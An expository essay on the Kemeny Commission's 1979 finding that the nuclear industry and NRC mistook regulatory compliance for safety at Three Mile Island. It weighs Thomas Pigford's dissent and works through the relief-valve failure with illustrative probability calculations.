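# The Kemeny Commission's Finding That Compliance Was Mistaken for Safety

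## The accident, the Commission and how reactors were licensed

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John G. Kemeny, investigated the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. It delivered its report to President Jimmy Carter on October 30, 1979. It concluded, among other things, that the nuclear industry and its federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to treat compliance as if it were safety. Compliance means meeting a regulator's written requirements, as shown by records, tests or examinations.

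The accident happened at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island station (TMI-2), on an island in the Susquehanna River about ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), a subsidiary of the holding company General Public Utilities, operated the plant. Babcock & Wilcox, the smallest of the four American reactor builders, had supplied the reactor.

### How water cools the reactor

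A nuclear power plant makes electricity by boiling water. Uranium atoms split in the reactor's core and give off heat. At TMI-2, the core held about 100 tons of uranium, packed into 36,816 thin metal fuel rods. In a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, pumps drive water past the rods and around a closed circuit called the primary loop. The pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch at TMI-2, keeps this very hot water liquid. In the steam generators, the water heats a separate loop of water, the feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. Feedwater therefore both makes the steam and carries heat away from the reactor.

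A large tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure in the primary loop steady. It normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and heating or cooling the water raises or lowers the pressure. A pilot-operated relief valve on top of the tank opens automatically when the pressure gets too high and lets steam out to a drain tank. If the relief valve fails to close again, operators can shut a block valve behind it. A loss-of-coolant accident is any accident in which cooling water escapes from the system, through an opening of any size. For such accidents, the plant had an emergency system called high-pressure injection, which could pump in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute while the reactor was still at high pressure.

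The reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods drop into the core and stop the splitting of atoms almost at once, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of the earlier output. If the water falls below the tops of the fuel rods, their metal cladding heats up. At roughly 2,200°F, the cladding begins to react with the water, which damages the rods and produces hydrogen. The uranium fuel itself melts at about 5,200°F. If the cladding fails, two more barriers stand between the radioactive material and the public: the steel vessel and piping of the primary loop, and a containment building with concrete walls four feet thick.

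### March 28, 1979

Thirty-six seconds after 4:00 a.m., with TMI-2 running at 97 percent power, the flow of feedwater to the steam generators stopped. A crew had been trying to unclog one of the units that clean the feedwater. The Commission thought water leaking into the air lines that operated those units' valves had probably stopped the flow. In *Three Mile Island*, an NRC-sponsored history, Walker (2004) holds that the cause was never established.

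The turbine shut down. With the feedwater gone, the water in the primary loop heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened after about three seconds, and the control rods dropped at eight seconds. Up to this point the plant had responded normally. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. An indicator light led the operators to think it had shut, so nobody in the control room knew that the reactor was losing water.

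Emergency feedwater pumps had started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. An operator found the closed valves and opened them eight minutes into the accident. The Commission judged that this delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was climbing fast, and inferred that the system held too much water. Their instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because the pressure would be hard to control without the steam cushion. About two and a half minutes after injection began, the operators shut off one pump and cut the other back, reducing the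 flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Soon afterwards they began draining more water out of the loop.

The water level in the pressurizer could rise while the reactor was losing water because the leak was through the relief valve at the top of the pressurizer. Had a pipe broken elsewhere in the loop, the operators would have expected pressure and pressurizer level to fall together. Instead, steam escaping through the valve lowered the pressure above the water, and water from the rest of the loop surged up into the tank. At first, the level also rose because the pumps were adding more water than was escaping, and because the remaining water heated up and expanded once the steam generators had boiled dry. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure in the reactor fell low enough for the hot water to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from,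 so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it by the pressurizer level, which kept rising as the reactor emptied. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and later testified that he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

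Shortly after 5:00 the four large pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. To protect them, the operators turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. As Walker explains, the moving mixture of steam and water had kept the core covered until then. Once the mixture stopped moving, the steam separated and rose to the top of the vessel, the water level sank, and the upper part of the core was soon exposed.

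At 6:22 someone had the block valve shut, ending a leak that had lasted two hours and 22 minutes. The Commission could not determine whose idea it was, but Walker credits Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had just come on duty. About 32,000 gallons of water had escaped in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the system's capacity. Nobody turned high-pressure injection back up to replace the lost water for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water, and shortly before 7:00 the plant's supervisors declared an emergency.

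The Commission concluded that the event would have remained a minor inconvenience for Met Ed if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had realized it was open and shut the block valve, or if they had left the injection pumps running.

### Damage, releases and cost

The Commission reached its conclusions without knowing how much of the core had melted, because nobody could look inside it in 1979. It estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, and it cited an NRC study's estimate that between zero and a few tons of fuel had melted. Walker reports that researchers later discovered that about half the core had melted.

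The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, the most worrying material, escaped, while 7.5 million curies of iodine stayed in the primary loop. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of noble gases also escaped, but the body does not absorb these. The highest dose to any member of the public was an estimated 70 millirems. People living within five miles received, on average, about a tenth or less of their annual dose from natural background radiation.

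One projection put the number of resulting cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles at 0.7. That figure is an average over possible outcomes. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the chance of exactly *k* deaths is e^(−0.7) × 0.7^*k* / *k*!, or about 50 percent for no deaths, 35 percent for one and 12 percent for two. The Commission expected some 325,000 of the same people to die of cancer from other causes, give or take 1,000, so no statistical method could have detected a few more deaths. Epidemiologists who later studied the area disagreed about whether cancer rates had risen, and a causal link to the accident is hard to establish.

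The Commission found that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, and officials had contributed to it. On March 30 some in the NRC misread a burst of radiation and recommended evacuation. That weekend others there wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

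The Commission estimated the direct financial cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion. Replacement electricity made up the largest share, ahead of repairs and the emergency itself. The estimate assumed the plant would run again, and the Commission warned that the cost would otherwise be significantly higher. TMI-2 never ran again, and its cleanup lasted until 1993.

The Commission calculated a high probability that, even if the accident had become a full meltdown, the containment building and the bedrock under it would have held back most of the radioactivity. It admitted that it could not be certain, and it called the accident intolerable either way.

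### The Commission's charge and its limits

Carter created the Commission by executive order on April 11, 1979, two weeks after the accident. He asked it to explain what had happened and to examine the utility, the emergency response, the information given to the public, and the NRC's licensing, inspection and enforcement at the plant. Congress gave the Commission the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath.

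Few of the 12 members came from the nuclear field. Kemeny was a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The other members included the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union, the president of the National Audubon Society, a sociologist, a professor of journalism, and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown, a few miles from the reactor. Thomas Pigford, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, knew the most about reactors. He attached a long separate statement to the report, disputing several of the findings. Over six months, the staff grew to more than 60 and took over 150 depositions, and the members held 12 days of public hearings.

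The Commission studied one accident at one plant, at a time when the United States had 72 operating reactors and construction permits for another 92 plants. It learned about the wider industry mostly through its investigation of the NRC. Its main conclusion reflects this limit, calling for fundamental changes in the attitudes of the NRC and, "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical," of the industry. Pigford thought even this went too far because, to his knowledge, the staff had questioned only one company from the rest of the industry, on a narrow point. His objection is strong against claims about how other utilities behaved, but weaker against claims about the NRC, which the Commission investigated directly and whose licensing rules applied well beyond Three Mile Island.

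The Commission did not decide whether the country should continue with nuclear power or how safe is safe enough. It said both depended on economic, environmental and political questions outside its charge. According to Pigford, the members rejected proposals for a moratorium by eight votes to four.

### How a reactor got its license

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 transferred regulation to the NRC, which was headed by five commissioners and opened on January 19, 1975. Walker notes that nearly all of its roughly 2,000 staff came from the old agency's regulatory side. The Kemeny Commission saw signs that some of the promotional outlook had come with them. Pigford objected that weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefit is not evidence of wanting to promote the industry.

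Licensing had two steps. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and, once the plant was largely built, an operating license to run it. At each step, the regulator's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, reviewed the application. A three-member licensing board held public hearings before construction, and often again before operation. TMI-2 received its construction permit in 1969 and its operating license on February 8, 1978. It cost about $700 million and began commercial operation in December 1978.

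Applicants did not have to submit complete design plans to get a construction permit, so the full safety review came only at the second step. The Commission pointed out that by then the utility had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and reviewers might hesitate to order major changes. Pigford replied that applicants described the major safety features well enough at the first step, and that the years in between let engineers incorporate new technology and lessons from other plants. Both points can be true, because Pigford was discussing what reviewers knew and the Commission was discussing what they would be willing to demand. The Commission's finding is cautiously worded, though, and gives no example of a change that the NRC declined to order because of the money already spent.

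For its safety review, an applicant analyzed a prescribed set of hypothetical accidents, called design-basis accidents, and showed that the plant's safeguards would keep radiation beyond the site within legal limits. This work focused mainly on the sudden break of a very large cooling pipe. Walker traces the concern to the late 1960s, when utilities were ordering much bigger reactors and experts realized that a melting core might break through the containment building. Protecting the public therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which was poorly understood. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had drained the model reactor and never reached the core. Years of argument over emergency cooling followed.

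A large break requires action within seconds, which only automatic equipment can take. Small leaks develop slowly and depend more on the operators' response, but they received much less study. Yet a government-sponsored study of reactor risks had found in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could be just as serious. Using that study's figures, the Commission concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected, given the more than 400 reactor-years of American operation.

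Under the single-failure criterion, an applicant had to assume that any credible component failure could coincide with the loss of either the external or the internal power supply and the failure of one more active component, whichever would do the most harm. The applicant had to show that radiation beyond the site would still stay within limits. If the failure of one component caused others to fail, the whole chain counted as a single failure.

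Pigford, who gave this account of the rule, added that its name was confusing because it required an applicant to assume at least three failures. The Commission had said more bluntly that applicants did not have to analyze independent failures of two systems, such as those at TMI-2. Pigford's correction is fair for equipment, but he listed only failures of components or power supplies, and at Three Mile Island the injection pumps worked until the operators turned them down.

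## What it means to equate compliance with safety

The Commission drew a general conclusion from gaps like this between meeting a rule and being safe, and worded it differently in several places.

In the Overview of its report, the Kemeny Commission noted a "preoccupation with regulations". It accepted that the NRC had to write rules, but was convinced that "regulations alone cannot assure safety". Rules as voluminous and complex as those of 1979 could become "a negative factor in nuclear safety", because utilities, their suppliers and the NRC all put immense effort into making plants comply. The Commission wrote that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety". It thought plants needed "an absorbing concern with safety" to be safe, not just compliance with narrow rules.

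The NRC gave its closest scrutiny to equipment labeled "safety-related", a label the Commission considered artificial. In finding G.8.c, the Commission wrote that reliance on such categories had made the NRC miss important problems and had led the industry to "merely comply with NRC regulations and to equate that compliance with operational safety". In recommendation B.1, it told the industry more mildly that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", so companies should also set and police their own standards. The Commission also criticized the NRC for concentrating on licensing plants and paying too little attention to keeping them safe afterwards.

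These passages contain four claims:

- A plant can meet the rules and still be unsafe.
- People in the industry and the NRC took meeting the rules as proof of safety.
- A large body of rules can reduce safety by drawing attention away from hazards.
- The NRC attended to licensing at the expense of operation.

The claims need different kinds of evidence, and the Commission had much better evidence for some than for others.

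### Meeting the rules without being safe

Met Ed's training program is a counterexample to the idea that compliance proves safety. According to *Energy*, a Time news article on the Commission's report, the program met the NRC's regulations, but the Commission found the standards themselves "shallow" and the training inadequate for responding to the accident.

Meeting a rule may not ensure safety even when the rule addresses the right subject. Met Ed met the NRC's training standard, but its operators still misread a leak as too much water. Rules can also leave out important equipment. Met Ed's quality assurance plan, its program of checks on equipment and work, covered the "safety-related" equipment that the NRC required it to cover, but the relief valve did not have that label.

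Compliance was still some evidence of safety. In his *Supplemental View*, a separate statement attached to the report, Pigford complained that the Commission's stress on people had obscured how well the equipment worked. He wrote that the containment building and its auxiliary systems protected the public, and that the accident would have been minor without the human errors. He added that earlier government studies had predicted far more core damage and larger releases of radioactivity when cooling was this poor. He was writing before anyone had seen inside the reactor. The later discovery that about half the core had melted weakens his point about core damage but strengthens his point about the containment, which held in a worse accident than he knew of.

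So compliance was good evidence about the containment building and poor evidence about the operators. Probability theory gives a way to state the difference. How much a passed test should raise confidence depends on the ratio

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe),

that is, how likely a safe plant is to pass compared with an unsafe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of well-prepared crews would meet a training standard and 90 percent of badly prepared crews would meet it too. The ratio is then about 1.06. Someone who began with even odds that a crew was well prepared should, on learning that it had met the standard, raise that probability from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If just 10 percent of badly prepared crews could meet the standard, the same result would raise it to about 90 percent. A shallow standard, in these terms, is one that crews can meet whether or not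 they could handle an accident.

### Taking compliance as proof

It is harder to show what people believed. The Commission heard a good deal of testimony about states of mind, and it reported that one witness, Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes. But he was describing an assumption that operators could only help in an accident. Someone could make that mistake about operators without thinking that a compliant plant must be safe.

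The better evidence is what Met Ed did not do when no rule required it. Its quality plan covered only items on the "safety-related" list. The Commission also found that management had not insisted on attention to detail, and cited a shift supervisor's testimony that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A company that asked whether its plant was safe, and not only whether it complied, might have been expected to address these problems.

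A company may do only what the rules require because its managers think the rules are sufficient, or because they suspect otherwise but don't want to pay for more. They may also expect nothing from the regulator in return for extra effort, which was Pigford's explanation. He wrote that the NRC's reluctance to give credit for safety innovations, along with rules he thought technically unreasonable, encouraged companies "merely to comply".

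Pigford and the majority therefore agreed about the behavior and disagreed about its source. An accident at a compliant plant should change managers' minds if they had mistaken compliance for safety, but if they were responding to incentives, it would change little until the incentives changed. Documents from before the accident, such as a memo in which a manager turned down an improvement because the NRC had already approved the plant, could help settle which explanation is right. On this point the Commission relied on conduct and on what people told it afterwards, so "merely comply" is a well-supported description of the behavior and "equate" is a plausible interpretation of it.

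### Rules that use up attention

The Commission's most surprising claim is that rules can make a plant less safe. It reasoned that staff have limited time, so the hours they spend showing compliance are not spent looking for hazards. This reduces safety overall only if the work displaced by the rules would have done more for safety than the work they require. A utility could also hire more people, in which case the rules would cost money without reducing the time spent looking for hazards.

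The Commission did not measure any of this. It did not count the hours that Met Ed's engineers spent on paperwork or compare heavily and lightly regulated plants. It said only that such rules "can" have this effect.

Some support comes from Pigford, who was not inclined to share the Commission's criticisms. He thought that some issues took up disproportionate effort although they had only a marginal effect on the risk to the public, and he attributed this to the NRC's inability to set priorities and match its resources to the estimated risk. He saw the lack of numerical safety goals as a separate problem, because it left the agency with no standard for judging whether a remedy was adequate. He also observed that a large percentage of the agency's staff were specialists in narrow topics, with relatively few engineers who could put an individual safety feature into the context of a whole plant.

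That informed opinion makes it believable that complying with many rules can take time away from useful work, but Three Mile Island is an awkward example. The NRC had asked for too little on the problems that caught the operators out: small leaks, training for unusual events, and a valve outside the "safety-related" list. To show that the volume of rules contributed to the accident, the Commission would have needed to identify useful work that Met Ed or the NRC dropped because compliance took up the time.

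### Licensing ahead of operation

The evidence on the NRC's priorities is much more concrete. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators interfered with high-pressure injection, apparently because they trusted the level reading. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but before March 1979 neither told other utilities what operators should do in the same situation.

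The Commission found that the NRC collected an enormous amount of information about operating plants but had no systematic way of evaluating it. Pigford agreed almost entirely on this point. He listed the lack of an effective system for evaluating this data among the agency's major problems, and said analysts should search the data for trends and patterns. He thought the Commission's overall conclusion would be better stated as a finding that the system had no effective way to learn from experience, adopt up-to-date technology, especially in control rooms, or develop competent people to run it.

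Pigford thought the Commission had overlooked some of the NRC's work. The Commission had found no systematic plant-by-plant review of whether older reactors needed changes to meet newer requirements. Pigford replied that the NRC had begun a Systematic Evaluation Program more than three years earlier, that utilities had supplied information about older plants, and that some had made physical modifications as a result. The NRC had also kept full-time inspectors at some plants for over a year, and unannounced inspections seemed to him common at some sites.

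They also disagreed about what inspectors should do. Pigford read the Commission as implying that inspectors should test a substantial amount of construction work themselves and rely little on the utility's own tests. He thought this was impractical because it would take enormous resources, and that the only workable method was to audit the industry's testing carefully. He may well have been right about the resources. But an auditor depends on the utility having tested the right things, and nobody had prepared Met Ed's operators for a leak at the top of the pressurizer.

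These objections show that the NRC was not ignoring operating plants, but they do not explain how it could investigate the Davis-Besse incident and leave other operators uninformed. Of the four claims, this one has the second most direct evidence, after the claim that compliance does not prove safety.

### Where Met Ed broke the rules

Met Ed broke several rules at Three Mile Island, and following one of them could have prevented the accident, so the accident is not an example of a fully compliant plant failing.

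The most important case concerned the relief valve. A high temperature in the tailpipe, which led from the valve to the drain tank, meant that hot water or steam was getting through. A plant procedure required operators to shut the block valve if the temperature exceeded 130°F. The relief valve, or another one near it, had been leaking for some time before the accident, but the block valve stayed open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor on March 28, testified that the logs showed readings of about 198°F. He recalled temperatures of around 230°F during the accident, and the plant's records show that they reached 285°F. He attributed the heat to the valve having opened briefly a short time before.

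Met Ed had also been running the reactor with both emergency feedwater valves closed, which its license did not permit. Workers had tested the system two days before the accident, but the Commission could not establish for certain who had left the valves shut, or why. The Commission found that the plant's event reports, the accounts of failures and mishaps that utilities had to send to the NRC, repeatedly omitted information and did not adequately analyze why equipment had failed.

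The table sorts these cases by whether Met Ed complied with the rule and whether the hazard was under control. A hazard counts as under control if it contributed little to the core damage or the release of radioactivity.

| | Hazard controlled | Hazard not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule met** | The containment building held back most of the radioactivity. | The training program met NRC standards, but the operators cut back high-pressure injection. |
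| | High-pressure injection started automatically. | The quality plan covered everything the NRC required, which did not include the relief valve. |
| **Rule broken** | Both emergency feedwater valves were closed, but an operator opened them after eight minutes. | Operators left the block valve open although the tailpipe was hotter than 130°F. |
| | | Event reports left out information and analyzed failures poorly. |

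The feedwater valves are the hardest case to classify because the hazard was real for eight minutes. They are listed under "controlled" because the Commission thought the delay made little difference, though the same violation might have mattered a great deal in different circumstances.

The table's entries on the training program, the quality plan and the feedwater valves show that compliance and safety are not the same thing. They are still related, because obeying the 130°F rule would have helped. Someone could therefore argue that the lesson of Three Mile Island is to enforce the rules more strictly.

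The argument for stricter enforcement has some merit, and the Commission's phrase about equating compliance with safety does not capture it. But stricter enforcement would have had to cover a valve that the NRC did not ordinarily inspect, because neither the relief valve nor the block valve was classified as "safety-related". The NRC's limited view of what mattered for safety affected both which rules existed and which ones anyone checked.

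Time reported that the NRC proposed to fine Met Ed $155,000 for safety violations at Three Mile Island, the maximum the law permitted. That was less than a six-thousandth of the Commission's lowest estimate of what the accident cost. The proposed fine also confirms that the NRC did not consider the plant compliant. But the NRC had no grounds to penalize Met Ed for a training program that met NRC standards, however badly the program had prepared the operators.

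### Similar explanations

Several other explanations of the accident sound like the Commission's finding, and the Commission itself sometimes ran them together.

Complacency after a good record differs from equating compliance with safety because it is based on past results rather than paperwork. The Commission observed that after many years in which no member of the public had been harmed, a belief that plants were safe enough had hardened into a conviction. TMI-2 had a license but almost no record of its own, since it had been in commercial operation for only three months.

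Pigford closed his statement by pointing out that 480 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States had produced no identifiable effect on the public's physical health. That record alone could not establish that the rate of harmful accidents was anywhere near low enough. If such accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 480 reactor-years is e^(−480*r*), which is still 5 percent when *r* is about 0.0062, or one accident in every 160 reactor-years. With 72 reactors running, that rate would mean a harmful accident roughly every two years and three months, though the true rate was very probably lower.

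Another explanation is the NRC's "promotional philosophy", which the Commission thought the agency had partly inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. This explanation concerns motives, since a regulator that wants the industry to grow may knowingly accept a weaker safeguard. Separating promotion from regulation, as Congress had done in 1974, addresses that motive, but a regulator without it could still approve an unsafe plant because it trusted a poor test.

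In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described something closer to the Commission's finding in his essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. Merton argued that an organization needs reliable behavior, so it presses its members to keep strictly to the rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose. They then cope badly with situations that the rule-makers did not foresee. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot on Richard Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

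Merton's official has stopped asking what the rule is for, whereas someone who equates compliance with safety may care about safety very much but measure it badly. The Commission's language covers both, since "preoccupation" suggests a displaced goal and "equated" suggests a mistaken belief. Merton also traced the problem to the pressures organizations put on their staff, such as promotion by seniority, and not to a defect of character. His view is closer to that of Pigford, who wanted reformers to look for the forces that produce attitudes, than to the Commission's.

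Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the rings, but engineers found such damage on early flights. They analyzed it, concluded that the remaining margin was acceptable, and flew again. Each successful flight made further damage look more ordinary. Vaughan stressed that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures. "Deviance" here means a departure from how the hardware should have performed, which people can normalize while obeying every rule.

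This describes the tailpipe at Three Mile Island better than it describes the Commission's own finding. The plant's procedure required action when the tailpipe temperature exceeded 130°F. Operators had become used to readings near 200°F, so a hot tailpipe no longer suggested an open valve to them, and an even higher reading on March 28 did not alarm them. They were not following the procedure, so they were not mistaking compliance for safety. The two errors may still reinforce each other if a plant's good standing with its regulator makes an unexplained reading easier to tolerate.

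### Pigford on attitudes and on the rest of the industry

The U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), the printed record of a joint hearing on October 31, contains the Commission's report and six statements by its members. Pigford's statement takes up about ten of the 18 pages of statements. He broadly agreed with the report's conclusions and recommendations, but he objected to building the main conclusion around attitudes.

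Attitudes before the accident "were not directly examined, nor could they be," he wrote. Investigators can draw valid conclusions only from the problems people addressed, the regulations they issued and complied with, and the events that followed. Even if someone could assess attitudes, he saw no clear way to change them with a rule or a reorganization. He preferred to treat attitudes as symptoms of forces in the system and to work on those forces.

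This is a fair criticism of the claim that people took compliance as proof of safety. The Commission could not observe what managers had thought in 1978, and witnesses who described mindsets in 1979 already knew about the accident. But Pigford did not apply his own standard consistently. He cited the industry's new institutions, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and an insurance scheme for the cost of replacement electricity, as showing "a significant change in industry attitude". If those actions can reveal an attitude, so can actions taken before the accident. His objection still has force, though, because doing the minimum is consistent with more than one attitude.

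The objection does not undermine the rest of the Commission's finding. We can tell that the training met the standard but did not prepare the operators, and that the lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach them, without knowing what anyone was thinking.

Pigford also disputed the cause named in finding G.8.c, the NRC's reliance on categories. He thought the NRC missed problems because it failed to recognize that equipment outside the safety systems could require those systems to operate too often, and because it gave too little thought to operators' ability to defeat them. His explanation is more precise than the Commission's but perhaps not very different, since a regulator that reviews one class of equipment much less closely than another is likely to learn less about how often that class causes trouble.

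Pigford's complaint about generalizing from one plant applies most strongly to the same finding. In G.8.c the Commission wrote about "the nuclear industry" without the limit it had put on its main conclusion. He said the staff had produced little proof that the problems they uncovered at the NRC extended to other companies. They had questioned one outside company on a narrow point, an incident at Beznau, a Swiss plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1974.

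The NRC's rules link Three Mile Island to other plants. If the NRC's training standard was shallow, any utility that only met the standard had shallow training. The Commission did not study the other utilities, so it did not establish how many exceeded the standard. At Davis-Besse, a different company's operators made a similar mistake about the pressurizer. But Babcock & Wilcox supplied both reactors, so the shared mistake could reflect its design and guidance as easily as a habit of the whole industry.

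### Other investigations

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, whose group published *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public* in January 1980. Like the Kemeny Commission, Rogovin's group found the main deficiencies in management, not hardware, and thought the NRC had concentrated on reviewing designs for licenses and neglected the safety of operating plants. It was at least as harsh about the agency as the Commission had been. Because the NRC paid for the inquiry, the group had no obvious reason to exaggerate the agency's failings, so its agreement is some evidence for the Commission's criticisms. But that agreement is mainly about how the agency was run and where it directed its effort, and an agency can be badly managed without mistaking compliance for safety.

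Later in 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published *Three Mile Island: The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a comparison of eight investigations. The investigations broadly agreed that people and institutions had failed as well as equipment, so the Commission's emphasis on people is unlikely to have been a peculiarity of its 12 members, few of whom knew the industry. But all eight studied the same accident, with many of the same witnesses and records. Although their agreement makes the account of Three Mile Island more reliable, it does not show how other utilities behaved.

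## The labels "safety-related" and "generic"

NRC reviewers could not give equal attention to every part of a reactor and every concern about it, so they used labels to set priorities. They had to examine equipment labeled "safety-related" but could postpone problems labeled "generic". Much of what went wrong at TMI-2 involved equipment that was not classed as safety-related or problems that were classed as generic, which were therefore left out of the close review.

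### What the "safety-related" label required

The utility proposed which equipment to label "safety-related", and the NRC approved or changed the proposal. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that there were no precise criteria for the choice. Pigford wrote in *Supplemental Views* that, by well-established practice, anything needed to prevent or limit a serious accident had to carry the label. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the practice left room for argument about which accidents were serious and what a plant needed to cope with them.

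Equipment labeled "safety-related" had to meet the NRC's design criteria and documented quality standards. It had to be testable and redundant, so that a duplicate could take over if one unit failed, and it had to keep working in accident conditions such as heat and steam. The utility's quality assurance plan had to cover it, and NRC inspectors checked it. The Commission found that the licensing review could skip all other equipment, that the NRC's design criteria did not apply to it, and that inspectors did not ordinarily check it.

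Pigford thought this description too stark. Unlabeled equipment still had to meet requirements suited to its everyday function, and the NRC checked it for items to reclassify. Such a check can find misclassified items, but it does not measure how often they break.

He also explained a rule that made the labeling more cautious. An applicant analyzing a hypothetical accident could not assume that an unlabeled active component, one that has to move or switch on, would work. The applicant could not, for example, rely on the relief valve to lower the pressure. The rule dealt well with equipment that fails to help in an accident, but it did not address equipment that starts one.

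The "safety-related" label also did not guarantee a thorough inspection. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's principal inspector for TMI-2 completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

### The relief valve and the block valve

The Commission's main example was the pair of valves at the top of the pressurizer. The relief valve was not "safety-related" because the block valve behind it could stop a leak, and the block valve was not "safety-related" because it had the relief valve in front of it. Each exemption looks reasonable if the other valve is dependable, but together they are circular, because nobody had to show that either valve was dependable.

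The reasoning also seems to conflict with the rule on accident analysis. Under that rule, an applicant could not count on an unlabeled component to work, yet the relief valve went without the label because of a block valve that was itself unlabeled.

Another justification was not circular. According to NRC's *Issue 70*, a later review of both valves' reliability, engineers had designed them for ordinary pressure control in a running plant. A plant did not need either valve to shut down safely or to limit the consequences of an accident. On that view, the valves lacked the label because they had no safety function. But a valve with no safety function can still cause a loss-of-coolant accident by failing open, and the designers had added the block valve because they expected the relief valve to leak.

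NRC's *Technical findings and regulatory analysis related to generic issue 70* notes that manufacturers built the pressure-retaining parts of both valves to the same codes as similar "safety-related" parts. So the metal body, which had to hold the reactor's pressure, had to meet a demanding standard, but the mechanism that opened and closed the valve, the part that failed at Three Mile Island, did not.

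The block valve also did not close automatically. Someone in the control room had to realize that the relief valve was open and then close the block valve. The exemption therefore relied on both the block valve and an operator who knew when to close it, and no equipment list could establish that the operator would know.

The condensate polishers, which clean the feedwater, are a less famous example. They belonged to the ordinary steam-making side of the plant and had no "safety-related" label. The Commission found that Met Ed had known of problems with them for 18 months and had taken no effective steps to correct them. Trouble with the polishers could stop the feedwater and so force open the relief valve, which also lacked the label. The licensing review did not have to establish how often this would happen.

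### Frequent small failures and rare large ones

The risk from a component depends on how often it fails and how likely the failure is to lead to something worse, so a valve could matter more than a large pipe.

The Commission counted nine times before the accident that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The company had not told its customers about these failures. Nine of its large reactors entered commercial operation between July 1973 and December 1978, and by March 28, 1979 they had run for about 30 reactor-years. That works out to roughly one stuck valve per reactor every three years and four months.

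This rate is approximate. If the failures were independent, a count of nine gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.57. The estimate of 0.3 is also probably a little high, because the sum leaves out the months of testing before commercial operation, when the Davis-Besse failure happened.

| Event | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve sticks open | 0.3 per reactor-year | Nine failures in about 30 reactor-years |
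| Nobody shuts the block valve in time | 1 in 20 | Assumed |
| Operators then cut back high-pressure injection for too long | 1 in 5 | Assumed |
| A very large cooling pipe breaks | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Assumed |
| Emergency cooling fails after the pipe breaks | 1 in 10 | Assumed, and deliberately pessimistic |

With these figures, stuck relief valves would damage a core 0.3 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.003 times per reactor-year, or once in about 330 reactor-years. Large pipe breaks would damage a core 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.00001 times per reactor-year, or once in 100,000 reactor-years. Stuck valves would therefore cause core damage 300 times as often as large breaks. Even if emergency cooling never worked after a large break, stuck valves would still cause it 30 times as often. The two rates would then be equal only if the combined chance of the operators' mistakes were about 1 in 3,000.

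The assumed 1 in 5 is also a low estimate of operator error, since it makes the injection mistake fairly unlikely even after the crew has missed the leak. At Three Mile Island, the operators made both mistakes because they thought the relief valve was shut and the system too full. If a crew that missed the leak always cut back injection too, the figure would be 0.3 × 1/20 = 0.015, or one damaged core in about 67 reactor-years. Nine reactors would accumulate that many reactor-years in about seven and a half years.

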